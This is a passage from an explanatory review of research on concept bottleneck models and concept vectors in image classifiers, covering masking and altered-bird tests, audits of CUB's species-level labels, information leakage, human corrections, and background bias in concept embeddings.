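**Masking.** The researchers cover part of the image and measure how much the score changes:

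relevant masking = (1/k) · Σⱼ |gⱼ(x with Rⱼ covered) − gⱼ(x)|

Irrelevant masking is the same average when the masks cover the region of a different concept that does not overlap with Rⱼ. A model that respects locality should respond to relevant masking but hardly at all to irrelevant masking.

### Failures without correlated concepts

Raman and colleagues first applied the adversarial measure to simple images with one to eight positions, each holding a triangle or a square. The shape in one position gave no information about the others, so using the wrong position could not improve a network's predictions. All the networks identified the shapes perfectly, yet the measure was at least 0.4 for every network and above 0.9 for those with seven layers. An algorithm could thus reverse almost any concept score of a seven-layer network without changing the shape that the score described.

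Deeper networks generally scored higher on the measure, even when the researchers held the number of parameters or the receptive field size constant. The trend did not hold for a simpler network without convolutions, where greater depth often lowered the measure and results varied widely between runs. It is therefore doubtful that depth itself causes the higher scores.

Changes to training did not solve the problem either. In networks trained long enough to become fully accurate, the measure was at least 0.9. A strong penalty on large weights lowered it to 0.5 but also lowered accuracy. Training on adversarial examples left the measure between 0.6 and 0.9.

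These results are weaker evidence of reliance on the wrong region than they first appear. The measure allows unlimited changes outside the region, including patterns that no camera would produce and that neural networks are known to be vulnerable to. A score that an algorithm can reverse with such changes may still depend on the right shape in every ordinary image. Raman and colleagues partly answer this objection with a version of the measure that penalises large changes. The penalty lowered the values, but they could still find slightly altered images with values near 1. This shows fragility to small changes, but only to changes that an algorithm chose to do the most damage.

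By contrast, masking tests on the same seven-layer networks indicate that the ordinary CBM mostly used the right part of the image. Covering the relevant shape changed the networks' scores by 0.500 on average, while covering another shape changed them by 0.052. A perfectly local model would also score 0.5 on relevant masking here, because without evidence about the hidden shape it would get half of its answers wrong.

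Two newer designs did worse on masking, although they did better on the adversarial measure. One is the concept embedding model (CEM), which Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, introduced to make CBMs more accurate when the list of concepts is incomplete. A CEM represents each concept by two vectors instead of one number. The vector v⁺ represents the concept as present and v⁻ represents it as absent. The network computes both from the image, estimates the probability *p* that the concept is present, and mixes them:

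concept vector = p · v⁺ + (1 − p) · v⁻

The label predictor takes the mixed vectors of all the concepts as input. If the model gives "webbed feet" a probability of 0.1 and a user corrects it to 1, the label predictor receives v⁺ alone for that concept instead of a mixture that is nine-tenths v⁻. Since both vectors come from the image, they can contain more detail about the bird than a single score can. The extra detail helps accuracy but also allows more leakage.

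The other design, the probabilistic CBM, represents each concept as a distribution of vectors to express uncertainty. The table shows the average change in concept scores when the researchers covered the relevant region and when they covered an irrelevant one. COCO is a collection of photographs of everyday scenes, and its concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons.

| Model | Triangles and squares: relevant / irrelevant | CUB: relevant / irrelevant | COCO: relevant / irrelevant |
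|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 0.500 / 0.052 | 0.113 / 0.107 | 0.144 / 0.095 |
| CEM | 0.380 / 0.355 | 0.035 / 0.034 | 0.024 / 0.020 |
| Probabilistic CBM | 0.384 / 0.329 | 0.008 / 0.007 | 0.024 / 0.008 |

Raman and colleagues recommend CEMs and probabilistic CBMs partly because their adversarial values were lower, at 0.72 and 0.64 compared with 1.0 for the ordinary CBM. But when triangles and squares were masked, covering the wrong shape changed a CEM's scores almost as much as covering the right one, which weakens the case for CEMs. This is better evidence than the adversarial measure that locality can fail with independent concepts, because covering one shape is a much milder change. An image with a covered shape is still an unusual input, so the cover itself may have disturbed the networks.

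### Masking birds and varying the combinations

On CUB, covering the relevant part of the bird changed the ordinary CBM's scores by 0.113, and covering an irrelevant part changed them by 0.107. The closeness of these two numbers is the stronger evidence against locality, because covering an irrelevant part should barely change the scores of a model that predicts each attribute from the relevant part. The small size of the first number is not a problem in itself, since most of the 112 attributes are absent from any one bird, and covering a wing that was never red should leave the score for "red wing" near zero.

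The masks were imprecise because CUB marks the centre of each body part but not its outline. Raman and colleagues covered the pixels within 30% of the image's width from a part's centre, except those closer to the centre of another part, so some of a long tail or spread wing could remain visible. They also tried larger masks that covered neighbouring parts, and many confident scores for the tail still changed little. Filling the masks with the average colour instead of black gave similar results. The networks probably inferred the tail's colour from the rest of the bird, which is consistent with the researchers' theorem on predicting one concept from others.

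Training on CUB encourages models to infer a concept from the rest of the image, because CUB's labels are assigned by species and give a tail colour even when a branch hides the tail. The gap between masking relevant regions and masking irrelevant ones was larger on COCO, where objects such as bowls and spoons are separate and appear in more varied combinations.

Raman and colleagues tested the effect of variety by removing some combinations of concepts from the training data. With half of the combinations kept, the image-exchange measure was 0.06 for the triangles and squares and about 0.14 for CUB and COCO. In all three datasets, the measure fell as the networks trained on more combinations. But removing a combination also removed every image that contained it, so the experiment does not separate the effect of variety from that of the amount of data. In Heidemann's experiments, too, smaller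 training sets made correlated concepts harder to distinguish.

### Blue jays with yellow crowns

*SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) replaces one attribute with another, whereas covering a body part only removes evidence. The dataset contains 38,400 generated pictures of birds from 33 CUB species, each with one attribute that the species does not normally have, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. A model that recognises crown colour should predict a yellow crown for that bird, while one that has memorised what blue jays look like should predict a blue one.

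Image generators have a similar difficulty. When prompted for a blue jay with a yellow crown, the generator tended to produce an ordinary blue jay. Bader and colleagues therefore generated the blue jay alongside a second bird that was easier to produce with a yellow crown. A diffusion model makes a picture by removing noise in many steps, and at each step they averaged the noise estimates for the two pictures wherever they were similar. They kept the pictures closely matched at first, gradually let them diverge, and discarded the second bird at the end.

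The researchers generated 500 pictures for each combination of species and attribute, then used a separate model to select the 50 that showed the attribute most clearly. People then checked samples and rejected unreliable combinations. In the remaining pictures, volunteers recognised the new attribute 94.0% of the time.

| Model | Reported the new attribute | Reported the removed attribute | Concept accuracy on CUB |
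|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 40.8% | 48.4% | 96.7% |
| Joint CBM | 34.3% | 46.0% | 96.9% |
| CEM | 45.7% | 12.8% | 81.3% |
| One network per concept | 0.4% | 0.0% | 79.4% |
| People | 94.0% | 3.2% | 82.5% |

The independent and joint CBMs correctly predicted nearly 97% of concepts on ordinary photographs. On the altered birds, they more often predicted the missing attribute than the one in the picture. This is strong evidence that their concept scores depended on the species. High accuracy on CUB is consistent with this, because the species determines the labels there. People have lower accuracy on CUB because they describe the individual photograph, which can differ from the labels for the species.

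The first two columns show that the CEM reported the new attribute over three times as often as the removed one, so its scores responded to the change to some degree. Bader and colleagues point out that every CBM they tested detected the new attribute less often than the 50% expected from guessing. That comparison is too harsh and less useful than comparing the two columns, because guessing would also report the removed attribute half the time.

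The networks trained separately for each concept follow an idea that Heidemann and colleagues tested, but here they almost never predicted that either attribute was present. They probably predicted "absent" nearly every time, which can give about 80% accuracy on CUB because a typical bird lacks most of the attributes. Their perfect record on removed attributes therefore does not show whether they had learned the concepts.

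Generated birds also differ from photographs in lighting, texture and detail, which may have lowered accuracy on all attributes. Comparing each altered bird with a generated bird of the same species with its usual attributes would measure this effect. However, a general loss of accuracy would not easily explain why the ordinary CBMs favoured the removed attribute.

CLIP and similar models had the same weakness to a lesser degree. In this test, the six models selected from all the options for an attribute, such as the possible crown colours, where guessing would be right 9.3% of the time. They selected the new attribute in 39% to 47% of pictures and the removed one in 18% to 27%. These models had not trained on CUB's species-level labels, so those labels cannot be the only cause. Photographs and captions on the internet also link blue jays with blue crowns. Developers often build post-hoc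 CBMs on such models, and the concept scores may have the same weakness.

### Robustness to other changes

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, tested whether a bottleneck keeps predictions stable when the whole picture changes. They compared a standard network with a post-hoc CBM built on the same type of network, using pictures from an image generator that they changed in two ways. A "geometric" change adds a little noise, of size at most ε, to the list of numbers from which the generator makes a picture. A "semantic" change reverses some of the generator's named concepts, for example from present to absent, before the generator makes the picture. They used 15 concepts for CUB.

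The researchers used only pictures that both models had initially labelled the same way, and counted how often each model's label changed.

| Change to the generated bird | Standard network | Post-hoc CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric, ε = 0.05 | 27.1% | 31.4% |
| Geometric, ε = 0.8 | 92.6% | 93.2% |
| Semantic, 1 concept | 42.7% | 45.0% |
| Semantic, 5 concepts | 77.7% | 80.1% |
| Semantic, 10 concepts | 90.0% | 90.4% |

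The CBM was slightly less stable in all nine conditions tested on CUB. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference for five concepts was statistically significant.

Both models were almost completely stable on RIVAL-10, a dataset with ten everyday classes. Zhang and colleagues made the test more informative by adding ten classes that resembled the original ones. Moderate noise then changed the standard network's label for 9.9% of pictures and the CBM's for 7.4%. The number of concepts had no consistent effect. When the researchers reversed ten concepts, the CBM was marginally more stable with 27 concepts and less stable with 36.

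Adversarial attacks on CUB images also had mixed results. The CBM resisted attacks on the generator's input numbers better than the standard network did, but it was more vulnerable to attacks that changed the generator's concepts.

A changed label can be correct in these tests. Reversing five of a bird's 15 concepts may produce a picture that no longer resembles the original species, and a CBM that had learned the concepts well should then change its label. Researchers cannot tell from the flip rate alone whether a change is correct. They would also need to know the right label for the altered bird, or check that each concept score changed when, and only when, its own concept did.

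Zhang and colleagues also did not build a misleading background into the training data, whereas Koh and colleagues did for TravelingBirds. A CBM can be less sensitive to a background that identified the species in training but more sensitive to general changes to the image. The bottlenecks also differed: Koh and colleagues trained their concept predictors on bird photographs, so the network's features could adapt to the concepts, while Zhang and colleagues left the underlying network unchanged.

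## Audits of concept models on bird photographs

Bader and colleagues used altered birds to show that a concept score can follow the species instead of the attribute it names. Audits look for the cause by tracing the accuracy of models trained on ordinary photographs to its source, as Saralajew and colleagues did for CBMs and CEMs trained on CUB.

### Labels that belong to the species

CUB has two sets of concept labels. The original annotators described individual photographs and recorded how certain they were. Most research on CBMs uses the species-level labels that Koh and colleagues produced by majority vote. Saralajew and colleagues found that the two sets agree on about 82% of image-concept pairs. This is low, because marking every attribute as absent would match the species labels almost as often. Agreement rose to just 84% when they kept only the labels that annotators were most certain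 of, about 55% of the total.

The mismatch has several causes. A branch or an awkward pose can hide part of the bird. The vote also removes differences within a species. Male and female mallards look quite different but have the same list of concepts, as Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*. Annotators made mistakes, and only one person labelled each photograph. In nearly two thirds of the disagreements, the annotator reported an attribute that the species label marks as absent, so hidden body parts can't be the main cause.

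Species labels change what concept accuracy measures. A model that recognises the species could look up that species' 112 labels and score 100% without examining any attributes, while a model that reported exactly what the annotators saw would score about 82%. The CBM in the audit scored 94.8%, which suggests that it often predicted what was typical of the species instead of what was visible. Some of the difference between 82% and 94.8% could be legitimate, because a model that made fewer mistakes than the annotators would probably agree with the species labels more often.

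### How well the concepts identify the species

Saralajew and colleagues also trained classifiers to identify the species from the per-image concept labels alone. The best classifier was right 37.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% for guessing. CBMs and CEMs often exceed 70% accuracy on CUB, so they probably use information beyond the annotated concepts.

The 37.5% is a reference point, not a strict ceiling. The labels contain errors, and a yes-or-no label for "brown wing" omits the shade of brown, which a model can detect in a photograph. The classifiers also had only about 24 training photographs per species, so more data might have improved them.

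The researchers fitted linear probes that predict the species from a model's concept scores. If a probe does much worse than the model, the model may be using information that is not in the scores.

| Model and concept labels | Model's own accuracy | Probe on scores | Probe on rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, species labels | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| CEM, species labels | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
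| CBM, per-image labels | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| CEM, per-image labels | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |

The CEM was 7 to 15 points more accurate than the probe on its scores. A probe on its internal concept vectors closed most or all of that gap, so the missing information was in those vectors, which users do not see. An ordinary CBM's label predictor receives only the scores, so its smaller gap probably arises because the researchers trained the label predictor and the probe differently.

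The probes also show that the CBM's scores contain far more information about the species than the visible concepts do. Probes trained with species labels identified 69% of the birds from the scores alone.

### Four routes into the scores

Saralajew and colleagues identify four design choices that can let species information into concept scores:

- **A wide view.** In most networks, each feature depends on most or all of the image, so a score for wing colour can draw on the bill, the pose or the background. BagNet, an alternative design, computes each feature from a small square patch.
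- **Shared features.** A standard CBM computes every concept score from the same vector, which encourages features that help to predict many concepts at once. The alternative is a separate set of features for each concept.
- **Vector length.** A standard score is w · g = ‖w‖ ‖g‖ cos θ, where *g* is the image's vector, *w* is the concept's vector and θ is the angle between them. Doubling the length of *g* doubles every score, even though the image matches no concept more closely. The alternative uses only cos θ.
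- **Training on the species label.** In joint training, the label loss pushes the concept scores towards whatever separates the species. The alternative trains the scores on concept labels alone.

To compare these choices, the researchers trained variants of one model, froze their concept scores, and measured how well a probe could identify the species from those scores. The images were 224 pixels wide and cropped to the bird. All the variants in the table used species-level concept labels.

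| View of each feature | Concept features | Trained on | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | Separate | Concepts | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33-pixel patch | Separate | Concepts | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17-pixel patch | Separate | Concepts | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9-pixel patch | Separate | Concepts | 76.2% | 15.9% |
| Most or all of the image | Shared | Concepts | 82.5% | 64.7% |
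| 33-pixel patch | Shared | Concepts | 77.2% | 20.6% |
| 33-pixel patch | Separate | Concepts and species | 70.6% | 55.0% |

When each feature was limited to a 33-pixel patch, the accuracy of predicting species from the scores fell from 72% to 43%, close to the 37.5% achieved with the annotators' labels. The researchers had cropped the images to the bird, so most of what lay outside a patch was the rest of the bird. The drop is therefore mainly evidence about which body parts occur together and shows little about the background. BagNet, the patch-limited network, also predicts concepts less accurately than the wide-view network and differs from it in other ways, so the narrower view may not explain the whole 29-point drop.

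Joint training raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy by 20 points, so the concept scores became more useful for identifying the species but less accurate as descriptions.

The evidence for the other two routes is weaker. Sharing features reduced the species information in the scores, though we would expect an increase if sharing were a source of it. Saralajew and colleagues attribute this to their use of cos θ in every variant, since one shared vector cannot point towards several concepts at once. Using cos θ throughout also means the table does not test the effect of vector length. In a separate test on a standard CBM, removing the lengths reduced species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%, while concept accuracy barely changed. But that CBM was far less accurate than the ones in the main audit, and its concept accuracy of 83% was little higher than it would have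 been if the model had answered "absent" every time.

### The head as a stand-in

The 33-pixel model matched 90.4% of the species labels, compared with 82% for the annotators. It may therefore still have been recognising the species, but from a small patch. Researchers can check this because each concept score comes from the one patch that best matches the concept. Saralajew and colleagues measured how often the centre of that patch lay within about 34 pixels of the correct body part.

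| Part that the concept describes | Trained on species labels | Trained on per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

When trained on concept labels assigned by species, the model predicted body, wing and tail concepts mostly from the head. The head predicts the species well, and therefore the wing and tail labels assigned to that species.

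Training on per-image labels reduced the problem, but the model still rarely used the tail or legs for the concepts that describe them. It also predicted the concepts less well, with an AUC of 0.70 compared with 0.83 when trained on species labels. Part of that difference comes from errors in the per-image labels, which lower the measured performance of even a good model.

The researchers then blurred the part that each concept describes. On a scale from −1 to 1, blurring the head lowered scores for head concepts by 0.755, while blurring other parts lowered scores for their concepts by only 0.135. We would expect this if the scores for other parts were based on the head.

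The CEM's concept scores hardly changed in the same test. On a scale from 0 to 1, they fell by 0.034 after blurring the relevant part and by 0.031 after blurring an unrelated part, which agrees with the masking results of Raman and colleagues. Yet blurring the relevant part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. A user who compared the concept scores before and after would have seen almost no reason for the new label.

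### Earlier audits

Researchers suspected this problem soon after Koh and colleagues introduced CBMs. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) made heatmaps for individual concepts. The "wing pattern" heatmap covered the whole bird, and the "leg colour" heatmap missed the leg. This happened with both joint and independent training, so the label loss cannot be the only cause. But the researchers showed only a few examples, and they suspected that existing heatmap methods might be poorly suited to CBMs.

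Furby and colleagues measured the distance from the brightest point of the heatmap to the part that the concept described, instead of relying on visual inspection. The average distance was about 100 pixels in images 299 pixels wide. A different heatmap method gave distances about a third larger for the same model, so some of the measured error comes from the heatmaps.

Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned the idea into a benchmark. For each photograph labelled with a concept, they placed a box 90 pixels wide around the heatmap's brightest point and checked whether it contained the correct body part. The "concept trustworthiness score" is the percentage of photographs that pass, averaged over all concepts. Ordinary CBMs built on eight different networks scored between 11.7 and 26.2. If the images were 224 pixels wide, as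 is usual, the box would cover about 16% of the image, and the lowest scores would be no better than those from randomly placed boxes.

Huang and colleagues also found, without relying on a heatmap, that removing a bird's head from a photograph lowered the model's confidence in "grey forehead" only from 86.4% to 82.7%. They suspect the problem comes from averaging the features of all image regions into one vector before predicting the concepts. The effect of a wide view in the later audit is consistent with this explanation.

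The same weakness appears in label-free CBMs, in which a language model lists the concepts and a model such as CLIP, rather than a person, estimates which ones each image shows. In *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) blacked out the region showing a concept and measured how much of the score remained. On CUB, two existing label-free models kept 87% and 90% of their scores, and the researchers' own model, designed to use the correct region, still kept 79%.

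For the model that kept 87%, the average score fell from roughly 0.86 to 0.75, so it would usually still have reported the missing attribute. Raman and colleagues found that label-free CBMs respond almost equally to covering relevant and irrelevant regions, so this small fall may come partly from the black box itself. CUB's species-level labels cannot be the only cause, as in the tests of CLIP on altered birds.

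A concept score that stays high when the relevant body part is hidden can still be a sensible guess, just as a birdwatcher who recognises a blue jay will assume that its hidden crown is blue. But it is a mistake to present that guess to a user as something detected in the photograph.

### Leakage

In the audits above, the score for a concept often came from the wrong part of the bird. Leakage, the extra information about the label that concept scores can carry, is a different problem. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures it as

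I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here *y* is the label, ĉ is the set of fractional ("soft") scores, *c* is the set of yes-or-no ("hard") values, and H is the remaining uncertainty about the label. The formula measures how much the soft scores reduce that uncertainty once the hard values are known.

Suppose the nature reserve wants to identify four equally common species, all with webbed feet and none with a yellow belly.

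| Species (invented numbers) | "Webbed feet" | "Yellow belly" | Rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mallard | 0.93 | 0.04 | 1, 0 |
| Gull | 0.97 | 0.04 | 1, 0 |
| Tern | 0.93 | 0.08 | 1, 0 |
| Puffin | 0.97 | 0.08 | 1, 0 |

The rounded scores are identical for all four species, so they leave 2 bits of uncertainty about which species the bird is. The soft scores remove all of that uncertainty, so the leakage is 2 bits. The explanation, "webbed feet, no yellow belly", is true of every bird in the table, so it does not explain why the model chose "puffin".

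Joint training encourages such codes. Margeloiu and colleagues trained models to grade arthritis from knee X-rays using only one concept at a time. The joint models had typical errors of 0.44 to 0.50 grades, compared with 0.59 to 0.80 for predictions from the concept's true value. The joint models could do better only if the concept's score also contained other information.

Leakage can also happen when the concept predictor never sees the label. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to score handwritten digits for "is 4" and "is 5", using images that contained neither digit. A second network used these two scores to predict whether each digit was odd or even, and was right 69% of the time instead of the expected 50%. A soft score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no", so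 it also records something about the image's general appearance. Even randomly defined concepts can carry information this way.

Rounding the scores removes leakage as defined by the formula above, but it does not make the scores grounded. In the audit by Saralajew and colleagues, rounding the scores of the CBM trained on species labels reduced the probe's accuracy by less than one point. The rounded scores were enough to identify most species, so a leakage test that compares soft scores with rounded ones would detect almost no leakage.

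### Whether leakage is always harmful

Most researchers treat leakage as a defect. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that training the label predictor on soft scores improves its labels but makes the concept predictions less accurate and manual corrections less effective. Espinosa Zarlenga argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) that some leakage is necessary because real lists of concepts are almost always incomplete. For example, a model restricted to a list of concepts that omits "scales" may be unable to recognise reptiles.

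Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the extra information covers what the listed concepts miss about the label, and if the information about each listed concept stays in the part of the model that a manual correction changes. To encourage this, training adds a second label loss, calculated after replacing all the concept scores with their true values. The label predictor then has to use the concepts when they are correct, and needs the extra information only for what they leave out.

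In one experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga reduced CUB's list from 112 concepts to 22. An independently trained CBM identified 47.6% of the birds. A leaky model, which had 500 additional unnamed inputs to its label predictor and was trained with the extra loss, identified 73.3%. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well, and the leaky model's accuracy rose when it received correct concept values. On average, 4.3 of the leaky model's five most heavily weighted inputs for each species matched those of the independently trained CBM. Without the extra loss, the average fell to 2.0, and some leaky models hardly improved when their concepts were corrected.

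This is good evidence that corrections can still be useful despite leakage, but weaker evidence that the explanation remains faithful. Five hundred inputs with small weights can together matter more than five with large ones, and the 26-point advantage must come from information that the 22 concepts do not express. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a model without leakage would explain no more and be much less accurate. But if a model really had no leakage, its label would follow entirely from the named concepts. Its explanation would then be complete even when its label was wrong, so the model with leakage is more accurate but explains its labels less completely.

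The unnamed inputs could encode the pond behind a duck as easily as the shape of its body. Espinosa Zarlenga treats such shortcuts as a general problem of neural networks and leaves them out of the argument, but accepts that leakage can make corrections much less effective when the images change. A developer who wants to use a leaky model therefore still has to check what the extra information is. Saralajew and colleagues agree that leakage can be benign but argue that researchers should identify its source before crediting the accuracy to the concepts.

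### Correcting one concept by hand

Suppose the reserve's model gives a mallard a score of 0.60 for "webbed feet" because grass hides part of the foot. A warden who can see the webbing corrects the score to 1. The label predictor learned from the scores in the table above, where mallards have 0.93 and gulls have 0.97, so this accurate correction makes the wrong label, "gull", more likely.

Independent training avoids this code because the label predictor learns from true yes-or-no values. With species labels, however, a mallard's "webbed feet" counts as present even when its feet are under water. A warden who correctly reports that no webbed feet are visible therefore gives the model evidence against a mallard. To help the model, the warden would have to enter what is typical of the species, which requires already knowing the species. Experiments that replace a CBM's scores with CUB's species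 labels also rely on this knowledge, so they probably overstate how much a real user's corrections would help.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) directly tested people's corrections to a model's concepts in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, which Saralajew and colleagues did not do. In their bird study, 342 participants distinguished two species of sparrow, with or without help from a CBM that was right on 80% of the images. Participants were right 73% of the time without help, 79% when they saw only the model's label, and 83% when they could also see and change its six concepts. They changed 33% of the wrong concept values and 5% of the correct ones. When they changed at least one concept, they were right 88% of the time, compared with 79% when they changed none.

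Participants chose when to make a correction, so the corrections may not explain all of the difference between 88% and 79%. About a third of those who could change the concepts never did. In a parallel study with fraudulent emails, where the concepts were more subjective, corrections did not improve accuracy.

The bird study also avoided the problems the audits found. Bogani and colleagues trained the label predictor independently, chose photographs in which all six concepts were clearly visible, and checked their concept labels by hand. Users of a jointly trained CBM with 112 species-level concepts would have none of these advantages and could not tell from the scores alone whether a correction would help.

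## Tests of concept directions found in trained networks

Most image networks learn without concept labels, so an analyst who wants to know whether a network uses "webbed feet" has to look for the concept after training, usually by fitting a concept vector to example images. Correlations can make this vector misleading even when the network works well.

### How correlation enters a concept vector

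A concept vector can come from a logistic classifier, which turns an image's activations *a* at one layer into a probability that the image shows the concept:

P(concept) = 1 / (1 + e^−(v·a + b))

Training adjusts the vector *v* and the offset *b* until the probabilities match the labels. A simpler method sets *v* to the average activations for images with the concept minus the average for images without it. Either way, *v* can reflect anything that distinguishes the two sets of images.

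Suppose one unit in the reserve's network has the value 1 when webbed feet are visible and 0 otherwise, and another does the same for water. If 90% of the example images with webbed feet also show water, compared with 20% of the other images, the difference between the two groups' averages is (1, 0.7). An empty lake then scores 0.7 for "webbed feet", while webbed feet on dry land score 1.

Correlation can enter in three places:

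- **The example images.** This is what happened to the vector above. If both sets of images showed water equally often, the vector would be (1, 0).
- **The network.** If the only unit that responds to webbed feet also responds to water, no choice of examples can produce a vector for feet alone.
- **The audit dataset.** These are the labelled images on which the analyst measures how important a concept is. If nearly all the water birds in them have visible webbed feet, a probe can seem to find feet when it is really reading the network's evidence for "water bird".

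### Putting the examples on random backgrounds

Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025), in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, tried to separate bias in the examples from bias in the network. They used Net2Vec, a method that also locates the concept in the image. A layer's output is a grid of positions, each with a list of numbers. Net2Vec multiplies the list at each position by the same vector *v*, which gives a rough map of where the concept appears. Training compares this map with the object's true outline and adjusts *v* to reduce the difference. The researchers also fitted a separate vector to each image and averaged the results.

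Each position in a deep layer can draw on much of the image, so the vector can still use the road around a fox.

The researchers tested 50 concepts from ImageNet and 20 from Pascal VOC, another collection of labelled photographs, in seven networks. They cut out the objects and gave them new backgrounds in three ways. First, they pasted each object onto a photograph of a scene. Second, they divided the background into eight irregular patches (Voronoi cells) and filled each with part of a scene. Third, they used an image generator to make backgrounds such as deserts, jungles and abstract patterns.

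For the first test, they fitted vectors to the original photographs and applied them to objects pasted onto ten kinds of scene. They measured overlap as the area shared by the predicted and true outlines, divided by the total area the two outlines cover. The table shows how much a concept's overlap changed on five kinds of scene, relative to its overlap on backgrounds of any kind.

| Concept | Field | Forest | Indoors | Engine room | Road |
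|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | −1.9% | −1.7% | +8.4% | −0.3% | +2.1% |
| Cow | +8.8% | +4.9% | −19.1% | −17.9% | +0.2% |
| Red fox | +3.5% | +4.1% | −10.0% | −15.4% | −0.9% |
| Car | +10.9% | +8.6% | −17.8% | −27.5% | −6.8% |
| Street sign | +9.5% | +6.6% | −12.9% | −19.7% | −9.7% |

The overlap was lower on roads for about four in five concepts, but most of the drops were below 5%, and for cows, horses and foxes they were below 1% or absent. With the averaged vectors, nine of the 20 Pascal concepts did better on roads than on other backgrounds. Schwalbe and colleagues nonetheless call the road results alarming, because self-driving cars need to recognise animals on roads.

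Detection of street signs worsened more on road backgrounds than detection of foxes did, although street signs normally appear on roads. Some of that loss may come from real signs in the pasted scenes. The true outline does not include these signs, so detecting them correctly would count as an error. The researchers filtered out backgrounds that seemed to contain the object, but the filter was imperfect. The road results show a weakness, but they are poor evidence that the vectors use the countryside to find animals.

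The results for cats are more convincing. Most concepts were harder to find in indoor scenes, probably because those scenes are cluttered, but cats and television monitors were easier to find there. Clutter cannot explain that improvement, which would be expected if the vector for cats also encoded features of rooms.

To find the source of the bias, the researchers fitted the vectors again with the example objects on random backgrounds, so that the scene no longer predicted the object. If the new vector does better on a difficult background, the original examples caused at least part of the bias. If it still does poorly there, the network's activations may mix the object with its surroundings.

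The new vectors were better than the old ones on random backgrounds and nearly as good on the original photographs. Cows, dogs, dining tables, motorbikes and people improved the most, so part of the bias for those concepts came from the examples. One new background per object was enough, and patchwork backgrounds were not clearly better than simple pasting.

This method is better at identifying bias in the examples than bias in the network. A remaining drop could occur simply because objects are hard to pick out in an engine room. Schwalbe and colleagues also did not test whether the networks' predictions failed on the backgrounds where the vectors performed poorly.

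### Explaining one network with two sets of examples

The choice of example images can change an explanation completely. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, explained one scene classifier using two sets of labelled images, ADE20k and Pascal. They fitted a simple model that predicted the classifier's output from the objects labelled in each image. The main concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. For "corn field", they were field, plant, sky and streetlight with ADE20k, and tyre, sky, dog, water and signboard with Pascal.

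Ramaswamy and colleagues then fitted vectors for 32 concepts separately in the Pascal and ADE20k image collections. The vectors detected their concepts well, with an average AUC above 0.85. But the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, so they were typically almost at right angles. The researchers suspect that differences between the collections caused this. For example, dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images.

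Two vectors with a low cosine similarity can still detect the same thing, because activations have many dimensions and many directions can separate the same images. Applying each vector to the other collection would be a better test. The changed explanations are more worrying, because a user could conclude from one of them that the classifier uses dogs to recognise corn fields.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that the concepts in an explanation are often harder to learn than the class being explained. "Bathroom" was easier to learn than toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub or screen door, all of which appeared in its explanation. This makes it doubtful that the classifier first recognises those objects and then uses them to identify the room. However, the researchers measured how easy the concepts were to learn in a different network, pretrained on ImageNet, so the scene classifier may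 represent them better.

### Separating correlated concepts in an audit

Even with good examples, a concept can seem important because it is correlated with the label in the audit images. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, ICON, meant to correct for this. ICON estimates how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept accounts for, given the other concepts and the label.

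Let *H* be a table of activations with one row per audit image. Let *C* be a table of the concept labels for the same images, with the true class label as an extra column. After putting every column on the same scale, ICON works as follows:

1. Find a weighted sum of the activations, h = Hu, and a weighted sum of the concepts, c = Cv, that have the largest possible covariance. Each set of weights has length 1. Statisticians call this technique partial least squares.
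2. Remove from each table the part that its weighted sum accounts for. Repeat step 1 on what is left, and stop when a new pair would explain less than 1% of the total squared covariance between the tables.
3. For each pair, calculate the share of the layer's variance that the concepts explain, which is ‖γ‖² · Var(h) · R² / Var(H). Here γ records how strongly each activation follows *h*, and R² is the proportion of the variance of *h* that the concepts predict.
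4. Divide this share among the concepts. Rank them by the size of their weights in *v*, then add them one at a time to a regression that predicts *h*. Each concept gets credit only for what it adds to those ranked above it.
5. Add up each concept's credit across all the pairs. The concepts' shares and the unexplained remainder sum to 1.

Suppose a pattern *h* in a skin-cancer network's activations correlates at 0.8 with melanoma. Some audit images also show the edge of a microscope lens, an artefact that correlates at 0.9 with melanoma and is related to *h* only through melanoma. The artefact's correlation with *h* is then 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so considered alone it would seem to explain 52% of the variance in *h*. ICON ranks melanoma first, with 64% of the variance explained, and the artefact adds nothing to that.

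Rane and colleagues tested this with real skin images and an artificial microscope artefact. They trained a network on images without the artefact, then added it to between 10% and 90% of the melanoma images in the audit data. As the artefact's correlation with melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94, a linear probe's score for it rose to as much as 12% of the total across all concepts and classes. ICON's score stayed below 1% in the last two layers.

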